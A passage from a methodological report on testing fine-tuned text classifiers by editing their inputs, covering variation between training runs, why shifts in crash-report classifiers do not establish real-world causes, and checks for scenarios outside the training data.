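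The comparison edit needs more care when all the training texts follow one template, as in the Michigan study. A classifier trained on 400,000 reports with identical phrasing was trained on no paraphrases of them, so its predictions might shift more with new phrasing than with any change of fact. Hardly any real effect would exceed that shift. A better comparison edit would keep the template and change a field that should have little bearing on the label, such as the day of the week. The tester could then compare the resulting shift with the shift after marking a driver as distracted.

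*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes toxicity classifiers that labelled "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. To check whether rewording alone changes the label, a tester could replace "people" with "persons", which also changes one word in four but keeps the meaning. If this changed the label too, the original result would be weaker evidence that the classifier treats the word "gay" as toxic.

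### Variation between training runs

Fine-tuning also introduces variation that a paraphrase cannot measure. A number called the random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of any new classification layer. Two classifiers that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate and still respond differently to the same edit.

The best evidence comes from group fairness, which compares error rates on different sets of real texts instead of on edited pairs. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned more than a dozen language models to detect toxic comments and repeated the training with different seeds. For each classifier, they measured the share of toxic comments it caught and the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged, compared both between comments that mention religion and comments that do not, and reported the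 larger gap.

On one dataset, the balanced accuracy of a large DeBERTa model ranged only from 0.79 to 0.80 across seeds, but its fairness gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, the same training procedure could give one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness in the study or one of the worst. On a much larger dataset, the gaps varied by up to about 0.05, so more training data may reduce this variation.

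*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites other work that found similar instability. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 versions of BERT from scratch with different seeds and found significant variation in fairness. In research on clinical texts, methods for reducing bias no longer gave a statistically significant improvement once the researchers allowed for randomness in training.

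A bootstrap over texts does not capture variation between training runs, because it reuses the same trained classifier. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared the two for speech models trained with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between training runs was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from one run. Speech models may differ from text classifiers, but the bootstrap has the same limitation for both.

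Some measures are much more stable. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.003 in its measure of bias. But that measure uses the model's internal representations, while a perturbation test depends on the final probabilities, which may vary more.

Kohankhaki and colleagues provide the closest evidence on edited texts. They used five training runs for each model, and the lower rate of wrongly positive labels for sentences containing "White" was significant across the runs, so the direction of an effect can stay the same when the seed changes. Their intervals may be too narrow for the four smallest models, because they trained each of these 15 times and kept only the five most accurate.

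A tester needs several training runs to support a claim about a training procedure. A company that only wants to know how its own classifier responds to gender can test that classifier alone. But showing that training on Michigan crash records leads a classifier to associate distraction with unsafe driving requires training several classifiers on those records.

Suppose five runs of the same procedure give excess log-odds shifts of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 for a label. With tens of thousands of test texts, the interval from the first run alone might be 0.9 ± 0.01. The average of the five runs is 0.5, and a 95% interval that allows for differences between runs is about 0.1 to 0.9.

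Such repetition is uncommon because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. That study used three seeds and reported the average bias and its direction in most runs. Expense is a weaker reason not to repeat runs with small classifiers. Baldini and colleagues could fine-tune models on their smaller dataset in ten minutes to an hour.

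## From a shift in the classifier to a claim about the world

A shift that exceeds the effect of paraphrasing and recurs in every training run is still only a fact about classifiers trained in a certain way. Crash researchers often go further. When adding distraction to a report raises the predicted probability of careless driving, they conclude that distraction makes careless driving more likely on the road. That conclusion needs four premises:

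1. The added fact caused the shift, and the change of wording did not.
2. The classifier's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.
3. The association in the data is causal, and does not come from a common cause or from the way officials filled in the records.
4. The data cover situations like the one in the edited text.

Comparison edits can test the premise about wording, and calibration checks can test the premise about frequencies. No test of the classifier can establish the causal premise, because a classifier that has learned its training data perfectly has also learned any flaws in that data.

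### How uneven recording creates an effect

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 drivers are distracted, and that distraction raises the rate of careless driving from 5% to 10%. Officers record the distraction for 80% of the distracted drivers who drove carelessly, perhaps because careless driving gives them a reason to ask about a phone, but for only 20% of the other distracted drivers.

| | Careless | Not careless | Share careless |
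|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Not distracted | 450 | 8,550 | 5% |
| Recorded as distracted | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| Not recorded as distracted | 470 | 9,270 | 4.8% |

Distraction doubles the true rate of careless driving, adding five percentage points, but the recorded rate rises more than sixfold. A perfect classifier would reproduce the recorded rates, so adding "distracted" to a report would raise the predicted probability of careless driving by 26 percentage points.

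None of the tests in earlier sections would reveal the problem. The held-out reports come from the same officers, so the classifier would be perfectly calibrated on them. Neutral rewordings might cause no shift at all, and more training data would make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it.

Uneven recording can even make an effect appear where none exists. If distraction made no difference and 5% of all drivers were careless, the same officers would still record careless driving for 17.4% of the drivers they marked as distracted and 4.7% of the rest. Gaps in the records distort the rates much less when they are even. If officers recorded half of all distracted drivers, careless or not, true rates of 10% for distracted drivers and 5% for the rest would appear as 10% and 5.3%.

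The error can also come from the label. Chen and colleagues explain that in Michigan the hazardous action is the investigating officer's opinion about which manoeuvre did most to cause the crash. An officer who learns that a driver was using a phone may record "careless driving" instead of a failure to stop. Distraction would then change the officer's choice of code without changing how anyone drove.

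### Common causes, consequences and missing trips

Accurate records would not be enough either. If a tester sets a factor to one value in every text, averages the probabilities, and then does the same with another value, the two averages are points on a partial dependence plot. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that such plots show natural direct effects, which are the effects of changing one input while the others keep their original values.

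A shift in the predicted probability is an effect on the model's output. It also estimates an effect on the real-world outcome only if the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, according to a 2021 result by Zhao and Hastie that *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites. Roughly, the other inputs must account for every common cause of the changed input and the outcome, and none of them may be a consequence of the changed input.

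Crash reports tend to fail on both counts. The Michigan texts, for example, leave out fatigue. A tired driver may be more likely both to miss what is happening on the road and to drive carelessly, so a classifier with no information about fatigue may attribute its effect to distraction. The texts do include the type of crash, such as a rear-end collision, which partly results from what the driver did. The edited report therefore describes a distracted driver in the same type of collision as before, even though distraction may matter mainly by changing the type of collision.

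Crash records also leave out trips without a crash. Suppose attentive drivers have 40 crashes from failing to stop and 10 from careless driving per million trips, and distracted drivers have 160 and 20. Distraction doubles the careless crashes, but their share of all crashes falls from 20% to 11%, so a perfect classifier would assign careless driving a lower probability for distracted drivers. If distraction tripled every kind of crash, the shares would stay the same and the classifier's probabilities would not change.

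### CrashLLM: relabelling crashes in Washington State

Before the Michigan study, *Learning Traffic Crashes as Language* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also drew conclusions about roads from edited crash reports. Fan, Wang and colleagues built CrashLLM by fine-tuning Llama 2 models on text versions of 2022 crash records from Washington State. They trained it separately to predict the number of people injured, the severity of the worst injury and the type of crash.

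Their test set had 842 crashes, of which 63 involved alcohol. To simulate twice as much drink-driving, they picked another 63 reports at random from the remaining 779 and relabelled them as alcohol crashes. They did the same with icy roads and work zones, then tripled the number of affected reports and finally relabelled them all. For each version they counted how often the model predicted each outcome. Doubling the affected reports had these effects:

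| Factor | Serious-injury crashes | Other predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | +10% | Fatal +200%; pedestrian and cyclist +16%; rollover +7% |
| Icy road | +27% | Rollover +30%; angle impact +12% |
| Work zone | +42% | Three or more injured +21%; right-side angle impact +20% |

The 200% rise in predicted fatal crashes started from a small number. All the extra fatal predictions must come from the 63 edited reports, so the model predicted at most 31 fatal crashes before the edit. It may have predicted far fewer, since a rise from one to three would also be 200%. Even the most accurate version of the model chose the correct severity level from five options only 43.6% of the time.

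Each report in the dataset already gives the number of pedestrians involved, and relabelling the driver as drunk does not change that number. If the model now predicts more pedestrian collisions, it has only classified the same crashes differently. The shift is therefore not evidence that drink-driving endangers pedestrians, though it may well do so.

Incomplete recording may distort the result for work zones. In three of the five sample reports that Fan and colleagues print, it is unknown whether the crash happened in a work zone. If officers fill in the work-zone field more carefully after a serious crash, the words "work zone" will predict serious injuries even where the work zone had nothing to do with them.

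Fan and colleagues nevertheless use causal language throughout. Their subtitle includes the phrase "What-if Causal Analyses", and they write that the model captures the influence of the three factors on "crash likelihood and severity". The claim about severity requires the causal premise. The claim about likelihood could not follow even with that premise, because every record in the data is a crash.

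### TrafficSafe: from sentence scores to policy

Several of the same researchers went further a year later in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 58,903 crashes from Washington and Illinois and called their system TrafficSafe. To explain its predictions, they used feature attribution instead of editing facts, with Shapley values dividing the model's confidence in a prediction among the sentences of the report. This supports the same kind of inference, because they take the confidence score to represent a crash's "real-world risk level".

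A driver's blood alcohol level accounted for about a quarter of the total contribution to predictions of serious and fatal crashes. A sentence reporting a positive level below the legal limit still contributed about 0.45 to the confidence score, while one reporting "zero or not offered" contributed close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that alcohol matters regardless of the amount. However, their second group combines drivers who tested sober with drivers who weren't tested. If police test more often after a severe crash, any positive reading is a sign of severity as well as drinking. That would help explain why a small amount of alcohol seemed to matter so much. This is a conjecture, but the analysis cannot rule it out while untested drivers are grouped with those who tested sober.

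The result with the clearest policy implication concerns work zones. Driving in a work zone contributed 0.03 to the confidence score when the driver was in the "zero or not offered" group and 0.22 when the driver had been drinking. The average risk level for a work-zone crash rose from 0.44 to 0.78. Zhao and colleagues suggest mandatory alcohol testing in work zones as a possible response. They discuss limitations in the handling of satellite images and the amount of computing required, but not confounding or uneven recording.

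The risk levels also depend on an unusual mix of crashes. In the original Washington data, crashes without apparent injury outnumbered fatal ones by almost 100 to 1. The researchers removed many of the non-injury crashes from the test set and balanced the Illinois data too. This makes it easier to compare performance across severity levels, but it changes how often a confident prediction is correct. When the model predicted a fatal crash with confidence above 0.6, it was right 97.61% of the time, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a real-world risk of over 95%.

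Suppose the ratio of non-fatal to fatal crashes is 25 times as high on the road as in the test set. With the same rate of false alarms per non-fatal crash, the model would raise about 60 false alarms for every 97.6 correct predictions of a fatal crash, up from 2.4. When it predicted a fatal crash, it would be right only 62% of the time.

Not every crash study uses causal wording. *Safety-oriented and explainable machine learning for KSI crash risk prediction*, which covers UK crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, presents its feature contributions as measures of importance within the model and warns that they do not imply causality.

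### The case for drawing conclusions anyway

Road agencies must make decisions about situations they cannot create on purpose. They cannot randomly assign drivers to drink before entering a work zone, for example, and records of some dangerous combinations of conditions are scarce. A fine-tuned classifier can produce a prediction within hours for any combination a tester can write down. Chen and colleagues present their probability shifts as a complement to traditional methods, and Fan and colleagues offer theirs as a reference for human decisions.

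This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses. A false lead does little harm if someone checks it before acting on it, and a classifier may pick up an interaction that researchers had not thought to look for. For example, the combination of alcohol and work zones is specific enough to test with better data. It becomes a problem when researchers also treat the shift as evidence for the hypothesis it suggested.

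Researchers often support a shift by citing outside studies that agree with it. For example, Chen and colleagues compare the rise in speed and stopping violations among teenagers with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In those figures, 35% of male and 18% of female teenage drivers in fatal crashes were speeding. The two match only loosely, because officers had coded few of the Michigan drivers labeled with speed and stopping violations as driving too fast.

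Even a close match with outside findings may not be independent evidence. An outside study that relies on police reports can share their biases. The findings may also have appeared in the text used for the language model's pre-training, its initial training on general text. Chen and colleagues consider the background information from pre-training an advantage. But the pre-training text probably includes a great deal about phones and teenage drivers, so a classifier could associate distraction with careless driving even if the crash records contained no such link.

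When a shift in the classifier agrees with a claim about the world, how strongly it supports the claim depends on how likely the shift would be if the claim were false. Suppose the shift had a 95% chance of appearing if distraction causes careless driving, and an 85% chance if it does not, because biased records or pre-training would usually produce it. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should then raise that to only 53% after seeing the shift.

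A tester can at least measure how much pre-training contributes to the shift, for example by shuffling the distraction entries among the training reports and fine-tuning the model again. The new training data would contain no real link between distraction and the label, so any consistent shift would most likely come from pre-training. A simpler check is to run the edited texts through a classifier without pre-training, such as XGBoost, which Chen and colleagues had already trained on the same reports. A similar shift there would show that the association is in the records, though not that it is causal.

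A study that measures the factor differently would better support the claim. For instance, cameras inside cars can record distraction whether or not the driver crashes, and they do not depend on what an officer thinks to ask.

### Changing the output and changing the true probabilities

The gap between a prediction and the world also matters to people who want advice from a classifier. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may ask what to change to be accepted. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, distinguish altering the classifier's output, M(x), from altering the true class probabilities, y(x), which for a loan are the real chances of repayment and default. A change that affects only M(x) fools the classifier, as an adversarial attack does.

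Their method first searches for a feasible change that moves the output of the classifier, M, towards a target. It then checks the change with a second classifier, the verifier V, which estimates the probability that two records belong to the same class. The researchers train V on pairs of records from the original training data. Because its task differs from M's, V is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

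The first classifier implies an answer to the same question. If it gives the original record the distribution M(x) and the changed one M(x′), the probability that both belong to the same class is the sum of the products M_i(x)M_i(x′) over all classes i. The method rejects a change if the two estimates are too far apart:

|V(x, x′) − Σ M_i(x) M_i(x′)| ≥ γ

Suppose a change to an application raises the predicted chance of repayment from 0.20 to 0.90. The first classifier's predictions give the two applications a 0.26 probability of belonging to the same class (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10). If the verifier's estimate is 0.85, the gap of 0.59 suggests that the change moved the first classifier's prediction without changing the true class. To set the threshold γ, Friedbaum and colleagues computed the gap for pairs of real test records from different classes and chose the value that 10% of these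 gaps exceeded.

They tried the method on four tabular datasets, not on texts. The verifier rejected every change produced by a well-known adversarial attack, and many produced by other methods. On an income dataset, with a medium budget for changes, their own search brought 76% of people close enough to the target before verification and 62% after it. For two older methods of finding counterfactuals, the share fell from 71% to 44% and from 69% to 49%. The two classifiers therefore often disagreed. Nobody observed people who followed the advice, so these figures do not measure what would happen to them.

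The verifier cannot detect a false causal claim, and Friedbaum and colleagues say that adversarial weakness and causality are separate problems. They use an example from König and colleagues, in which a loan applicant rents a post office box in a wealthy neighbourhood. If people with such addresses repay more often, a classifier may respond to the new address, even though it does not improve the applicant's finances. A verifier trained on the same data can learn the same association and accept the change.

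One of the paper's own results, on a set of German loan applications, looks similar. The method brought 73% of applicants close enough to the target at no cost, by closing empty accounts, and the figure was still 58% after verification. Closing an empty account probably would not make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

The verifier would also miss the bias in the distracted-driver example. A perfect classifier gives careless driving a probability of 0.048 without recorded distraction and 0.308 with it, which implies a 0.67 probability that one driver of each kind would belong to the same class. A perfect verifier trained on the same records would also give 0.67, so the gap would be zero. The true rates of 5% and 10% imply a probability of 0.86.

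The reason is that y(x) is defined as the probability of a class among cases with the inputs x. In the biased records, 30.8% is the correct share of careless drivers among those recorded as distracted, but it is the wrong estimate of what happens when a driver becomes distracted. The method lets users restrict the search to changes they believe have a causal effect, but that belief has to come from outside the classifier.

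### What each kind of claim requires

The claims that researchers make from such shifts differ in how much they need beyond the edited pairs:

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This classifier gives careless driving more probability when a report mentions distraction | A comparison edit |
| Officers record careless driving more often when they record distraction | A calibration check, or a direct count of the records |
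| Distracted drivers in crashes are more often careless | Rates at which officers detect distraction |
| Distraction causes careless driving | Detection rates, data on common causes and data on trips without crashes |
| Distraction causes crashes | Data on common causes and on trips without crashes |
| A new rule would prevent crashes | Evidence of how drivers respond to the rule |

Only the first claim is about the classifier alone. It stays true even if the police records are badly biased, and it is useful to anyone who audits or deploys the model.

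Outside data can sometimes correct a biased estimate. In the distracted-driver example, an audit might find that officers detect distraction in 80% of careless cases and 20% of the others. Dividing the 80 recorded careless drivers by 0.8 and the 180 others by 0.2 recovers the true numbers, 100 and 900. But errors in the audit change the result. If the audit wrongly put the detection rate for careless cases at 60%, the same records would imply that distraction raises careless driving from 4.6% to 12.9%, nearly tripling it instead of doubling it.

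The most useful data for the work-zone proposal would come from testing every driver in a sample of work-zone crashes, whatever the injuries, and in a similar sample of crashes on other roads. That would separate sober drivers from untested ones. Finding out whether mandatory testing would make people drink less before driving would instead require a trial or a comparison of places with and without the rule.

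## Scenarios the data do not contain

Testers often edit a text to get a prediction about a rare event. Chen and colleagues, for example, wanted to study crashes involving two distracted or two teenage drivers because existing records contain few of them. Predictions are most useful when records are scarce, but the classifier then also has the least evidence to base them on.

### Five kinds of absence

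A scenario can be missing from the data in several ways:

| What is missing | Example from crash research |
|---|---|
| Enough cases of a value | Drivers aged 16 or 17, about 4% of those in the Michigan data |
| Enough cases of a combination of common values | Poor visibility, a slippery road and late braking in the same crash |
| Any case of a value | Tired or drunk drivers, because the Michigan texts omit fatigue and alcohol |
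| The outcome, from the label set | A hazardous action that the officer coded as "Other" |
| The present-day world | A crash in 2026, because the Michigan records end in 2023 |

Rare combinations of conditions are easy to overlook because each condition may be ordinary. In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) criticise crash simulators for usually varying conditions such as road friction independently, so that some dangerous combinations seldom occur at a realistic rate. Developers then check the total distance simulated instead of how many dangerous combinations the simulation covered. The size of a training set can be misleading in the same way, since even 582,307 crash reports may include very few examples of a particular combination.

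A change in the world is the hardest gap in the data to notice, because new texts may look exactly like old ones. Suppose a new law led officers to ask every driver about phone use. The word "distracted" would then apply to many more drivers, and the frequencies the classifier had learned would be wrong. Because the reports would read the same as before, only new labelled records could reveal the error.

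### Counting the cases

Before testing a classifier on a rare scenario, a tester should count how often it occurs in the data. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of their crashes involved two distracted drivers. If 4% of drivers were distracted, independently of each other, both drivers would be distracted in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of crashes. That is about 930 of the 582,307 crashes, including about 140 in the test set, so the scenario would be rare but not absent. Exactly one driver would be distracted in 7.7% of crashes, or about 44,700.

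The real counts could be quite different. An officer who asks one driver about a phone may also ask the other, which would make cases with two distracted drivers more common than this estimate. Such cases would be less common if officers mostly record distraction for the driver they blame. Researchers should report the actual count, which is in the database.

With 930 cases, a tester could answer some questions without a classifier. If officers blamed both drivers in 10% of those crashes, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 12%. This figure would describe crashes in which both drivers really were distracted, while the edit is meant to show what would happen if both drivers were distracted in every crash in the test set. To estimate that from the records, the tester would have to compare similar crashes, and the number of similar crashes falls quickly with each detail that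 must match. If 5% of the 930 crashes happened on icy roads, about 47 would remain, and if 5% of those involved a teenage driver, only two or three would be left.

### When the answer comes from the model

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) give the example of a model that estimates how much the US president's approval rating would fall if inflation rose by two percentage points. The same model will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, although the data contain nothing like it.

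Outside the range of the data, models that fit equally well can give very different predictions. For example, suppose all the data lie between x = 1 and x = 2. In that range, the curve y = x² and the straight line y = 3x − 2.125 never differ by more than 0.125, so noisy data could hardly distinguish them. At x = 6, the curve gives 36 and the line gives about 15.9. We cannot tell from the data which is right, so the prediction depends on which formula the researcher chose. An ordinary confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, because its calculation assumes that the chosen formula is correct.

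King and Zeng prove a limit on how far two such models can disagree. Let g₁ and g₂ be models that give the same prediction at a point X* in the middle of the data, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes that they can have. Then at any other point x,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

Two models that make the same prediction on the data can disagree more as the distance from the data grows, because each can move away from the shared prediction by at most its steepest slope times the distance, and the two may move in opposite directions. This is only an upper limit, and two models may happen to agree far from the data. The limit is less useful for text classifiers because their predictions can change abruptly, as Ahmed's did after the deletion of the silvery scales. With slopes that steep, the limit rules out almost no disagreement, even close to the data.

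### The convex hull test

To decide whether a question goes beyond the data, King and Zeng use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every data point. For one variable, it is the range from the lowest value to the highest. For two, it is the polygon that a rubber band would form if stretched around the points. A point x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the data points:

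x = w₁x₁ + … + w_n x_n, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one

Predicting inside the convex hull of the data is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) illustrates the difference with foreign aid after natural disasters. Data from countries with one or three disasters in a year narrow the range of reasonable aid estimates for two disasters much more than for four.

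King and Zeng applied the hull test to research on democracy, using an edit much like those in perturbation testing. They took 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa, leaving the other variables unchanged. Only 28.4% of the edited records fell inside the hull. An autocratic Poland in 1990 was inside because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 was outside.

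*Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) accepts that the convex hull test may be too strict if a researcher can justify stronger assumptions about how the data arose. In reply to critics who proposed such assumptions, it argues that observational data cannot test them. The test can also be too lenient, because a point may lie inside the hull but in a large gap between the data points.

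### Why the test does not carry over simply to text

The hull test works on numbers, so a tester has to convert each text first. For texts made from database fields, the obvious way is to code every yes-or-no field as 1 or 0. A weighted average of ones and zeros can equal 1 only if every record with a positive weight has a 1. An edited record therefore lies inside the hull only if real records match it on every yes-or-no field. The same is true of fields with several categories once the tester splits them into yes-or-no variables. Only numerical fields, such as age, can be interpolated.

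For the Michigan texts, the test would mostly check whether the exact combination of weather, road, crash type and other facts had occurred before. Many ordinary reports would probably fail it, so a tester who tries it should also report how many unedited test texts pass.

The other option is to use the classifier's internal representation of each text, which for the Michigan model is a list of 2,048 numbers. Here the test fails for a different reason, the number of dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. A new point is likely to fall inside the hull of N earlier ones only if N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. With 100 dimensions, that is already about 11 trillion points.

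Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem with real images. When they used 10 randomly chosen numbers from a trained network's 512-number representation, at least 90% of the test images in each of three datasets lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% or less. Such networks classify ordinary test images like these well, so the researchers conclude that lying outside the hull does not indicate that a prediction will be poor.

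This is a good reason not to use the hull of a classifier's representations, but King and Zeng's concern remains. The test images came from the same source as the training images, whereas an edited report may describe a situation unlike any in the data it came from. A tester still needs another way to measure how far an edited report is from real ones.

### What pretraining might add

The best argument for using a fine-tuned language model on scenarios missing from the data is that it also has background information from pretraining, which Chen and colleagues consider an advantage.

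If a tester changed a Michigan report to say that a driver was "drowsy", and that word appeared in none of the training reports, the conventional classifiers in the Michigan study would ignore it, because they relied on the frequencies of words in their vocabulary. A pretrained model was probably trained on text that uses "drowsy" in contexts similar to those of "tired" and "inattentive", and may respond to it much as it responds to "distracted". That could be an advantage, but the response might also be wrong, because drowsy drivers may make different errors from distracted ones.

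It is also unclear how much background knowledge affects the final probabilities. The Michigan model's seven label tokens had no meaning before fine-tuning. Its pretraining text may have included the fact that tired drivers drift out of their lanes, but the model learned which token stands for lane violations only from the crash reports. It would have to connect that fact to the token through other associations in those reports.

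A plausible prediction is weak evidence that the model made this connection, because a model that repeats common beliefs about drivers would also make plausible predictions. The evidence would be stronger if the pretrained model predicted the labels of real cases of a scenario missing from the fine-tuning data more accurately than both a classifier without pretraining and a baseline that assumes the new fact changes nothing.

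### Outcomes with no label

The Michigan classifier has no output for text that fits none of its seven labels. Softmax makes the probabilities of those labels sum to one, even if the input is a cake recipe.

This matters when an edit makes an unlisted outcome more likely. Suppose that a certain kind of crash has these true probabilities, and that mentioning a driver's history of seizures makes a medical emergency, which has no label, more probable:

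| | Failure to stop | Right-of-way violation | Other listed errors | Medical emergency (no label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability before the edit | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| True probability after the edit | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Best possible prediction, before and after | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |

The edit halves the true probability of every listed error, so the total for the three available labels falls from 0.60 to 0.30. A perfect classifier with only those labels would divide each probability by the total, so its predictions would not change and the tester would measure no shift.

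Outcomes missing from a classifier's labels may be common. Before training, Chen and colleagues removed 282,573 driver records, about 15% of the total at that stage, because the hazardous action was coded "Other" or "Unknown". Training the classifier with an "Other" label would have allowed probability to shift to that label. But such a label usually covers many unrelated outcomes, and its probability would not necessarily rise for a kind of outcome absent from the training data.

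### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the probabilities from a common type of neural network become less even as its input becomes less familiar, so they do not warn the tester that the input is unfamiliar.

A ReLU network uses a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are linear functions of the input. An input that keeps moving away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. In almost every direction, the differences between the logits then grow in proportion to the distance, and one softmax probability approaches 1.

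For example, suppose there are two labels and the logit difference is half the distance. At a distance of 2, the higher probability is 0.73. At 10 it is 0.993, and at 24 it is 0.999994. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would only double the distance needed to reach each of these values. Rejecting low-confidence predictions would not help either, because these predictions have high confidence.

The theorem does not apply directly to the classifiers in this report's main examples. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, while a text consists of a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Models such as Llama also contain operations that are not linear within regions, and they repeatedly rescale their representations, which keeps those representations from growing indefinitely. Confidence can still be very high within these limits, as when Ahmed's classifier gave impetigo a probability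 of 99.59%.

Recent results for fine-tuned language models are mixed. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on datasets inside and outside the training domain.

 

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports that the versions trained by reinforcement learning were so overconfident that their confidence scores were of little use. Supervised fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues used, generally gave better calibration. Adding a calibration term to the reinforcement learning removed the extreme overconfidence, including on the unfamiliar datasets.

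*CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to report their confidence in answers to mathematics problems. The training also improved calibration on two sets of questions from other fields, but the remaining errors show that calibration on unfamiliar tasks "remains challenging". The study did not test the effect of changing one fact in a familiar text, so its results may not carry over to edited reports. Calibration is also defined relative to a particular distribution of data, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out, and editing every report changes that distribution.

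### Deleted words

Deleting words can produce texts unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied methods that measure a word's importance by deleting it or replacing it with a mask token.

One example is a BERT classifier fine-tuned to predict the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with the mask token and records how the prediction changes. But the fine-tuning data never included the mask token on its own, so the classifier did not learn from them what to predict for it. Its prediction for the mask token, and therefore the measured importance of every word, depends largely on the model's starting point and the random seed.

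The measured change is still a fact about that particular classifier, but Hase and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to interpret it as something the classifier learned from the data. As a remedy, they add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average and made the classifiers much more robust to missing words.

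The same training could help with tests like Ahmed's. A classifier that had seen many incomplete descriptions of psoriasis would have some basis for estimating how likely psoriasis is when the description doesn't mention scales. But it would be a different classifier, so its results would not show how the original one behaves. Ahmed's deletions, which removed one clause of four and left readable text, were also much milder than those in the study by Hase and colleagues.

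### Checks on an edited text

Testers can use several checks to find edited texts that are too unfamiliar, but each of them misses some problems.

Perplexity can reveal unlikely content as well as poor fluency. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues compared the perplexity of original and edited clinical notes, expecting a note to become less probable the further the new value was from the original. In a long text, however, a single strange word has little effect on perplexity. If an edit makes one token in a 200-token report a thousand times less probable and changes nothing else, the perplexity rises only from 10 to about 10.35. The probabilities of the changed words and those that follow are a better measure. A general language model may also assign a normal probability to "both drivers were distracted" even if the crash reports in the training data never include it. A model trained on those reports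 would be more informative.

Distance from the training data is another check. For records with fields, King and Zeng use a version of Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each field by that field's range and then averages over all K fields:

G² = (1/K) Σ |x_k − x′_k| / r_k

They then calculate the share of real records within a chosen distance of the edited one. In the democracy data, with a cut-off of about 0.1, this share was about 25% for a democratic Hungary in 1989 and almost zero for a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

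But changing one of 20 fields can move a record by at most 0.05, so an edited record is always close to its original, even if the new combination of values is impossible. A tester should therefore also check whether any nearby real records share the new value. Distances between a classifier's internal representations can also make an unfamiliar text look familiar, because fine-tuning may place two texts close together when the classifier ignores the difference between them.

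A tester can also fine-tune several classifiers and compare their predictions. If they are equally accurate on real reports but disagree about the edited ones, the data do not show which prediction is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because classifiers built from the same pretrained model and the same records can make the same mistake. King and Zeng similarly criticize researchers who test only a few convenient variations of one model. Including a different type of classifier, such as XGBoost, makes the comparison a stricter test.

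Finally, the classifier could abstain when a text is too unfamiliar. A rule based on the classifier's own confidence will miss its confident errors, so the rule should use one of the other checks. Hein and colleagues instead trained image classifiers to give every class equal probability when the input is random noise. In a stronger version, they also searched near each noise image for the most confident prediction and trained the network to be less confident there. For text, the difficulty would be choosing suitable examples, since a classifier that is uncertain about random words may still be confident about a fluent but impossible report. Testers should report how often the classifier abstained, because the results describe only the texts it labeled.

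### Withholding a real scenario

None of these checks shows whether a predicted shift is correct. To find that out, a tester can hide a scenario that does occur in the data and see whether the classifier predicts it. With two distracted drivers, the procedure would be:

1. Remove every crash with two distracted drivers from the training data and fine-tune the classifier on the rest.
2. Match each removed crash with a real crash that had no distracted driver but was similar in road, weather, crash type and other recorded facts.
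3. Edit the matched reports so that both drivers are distracted, and calculate the average change in each label's probability.
4. Compare these changes with the differences in recorded label frequencies between the removed crashes and their matches.

Matching is necessary because crashes with two distracted drivers may differ from other crashes in many other ways, such as the type of road, that could explain a difference in labels. Even with matching, the test shows only whether the classifier can predict what officers would record.

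The number of withheld cases limits how small a shift the test can detect. With 930 pairs, a rise in a label's frequency from 5% to 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a tester could easily distinguish it from no change. Smaller shifts would be harder to confirm. The 56.76% relative rise that Chen and colleagues reported for the label blaming both drivers was probably no more than two percentage points, and a shift that small would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

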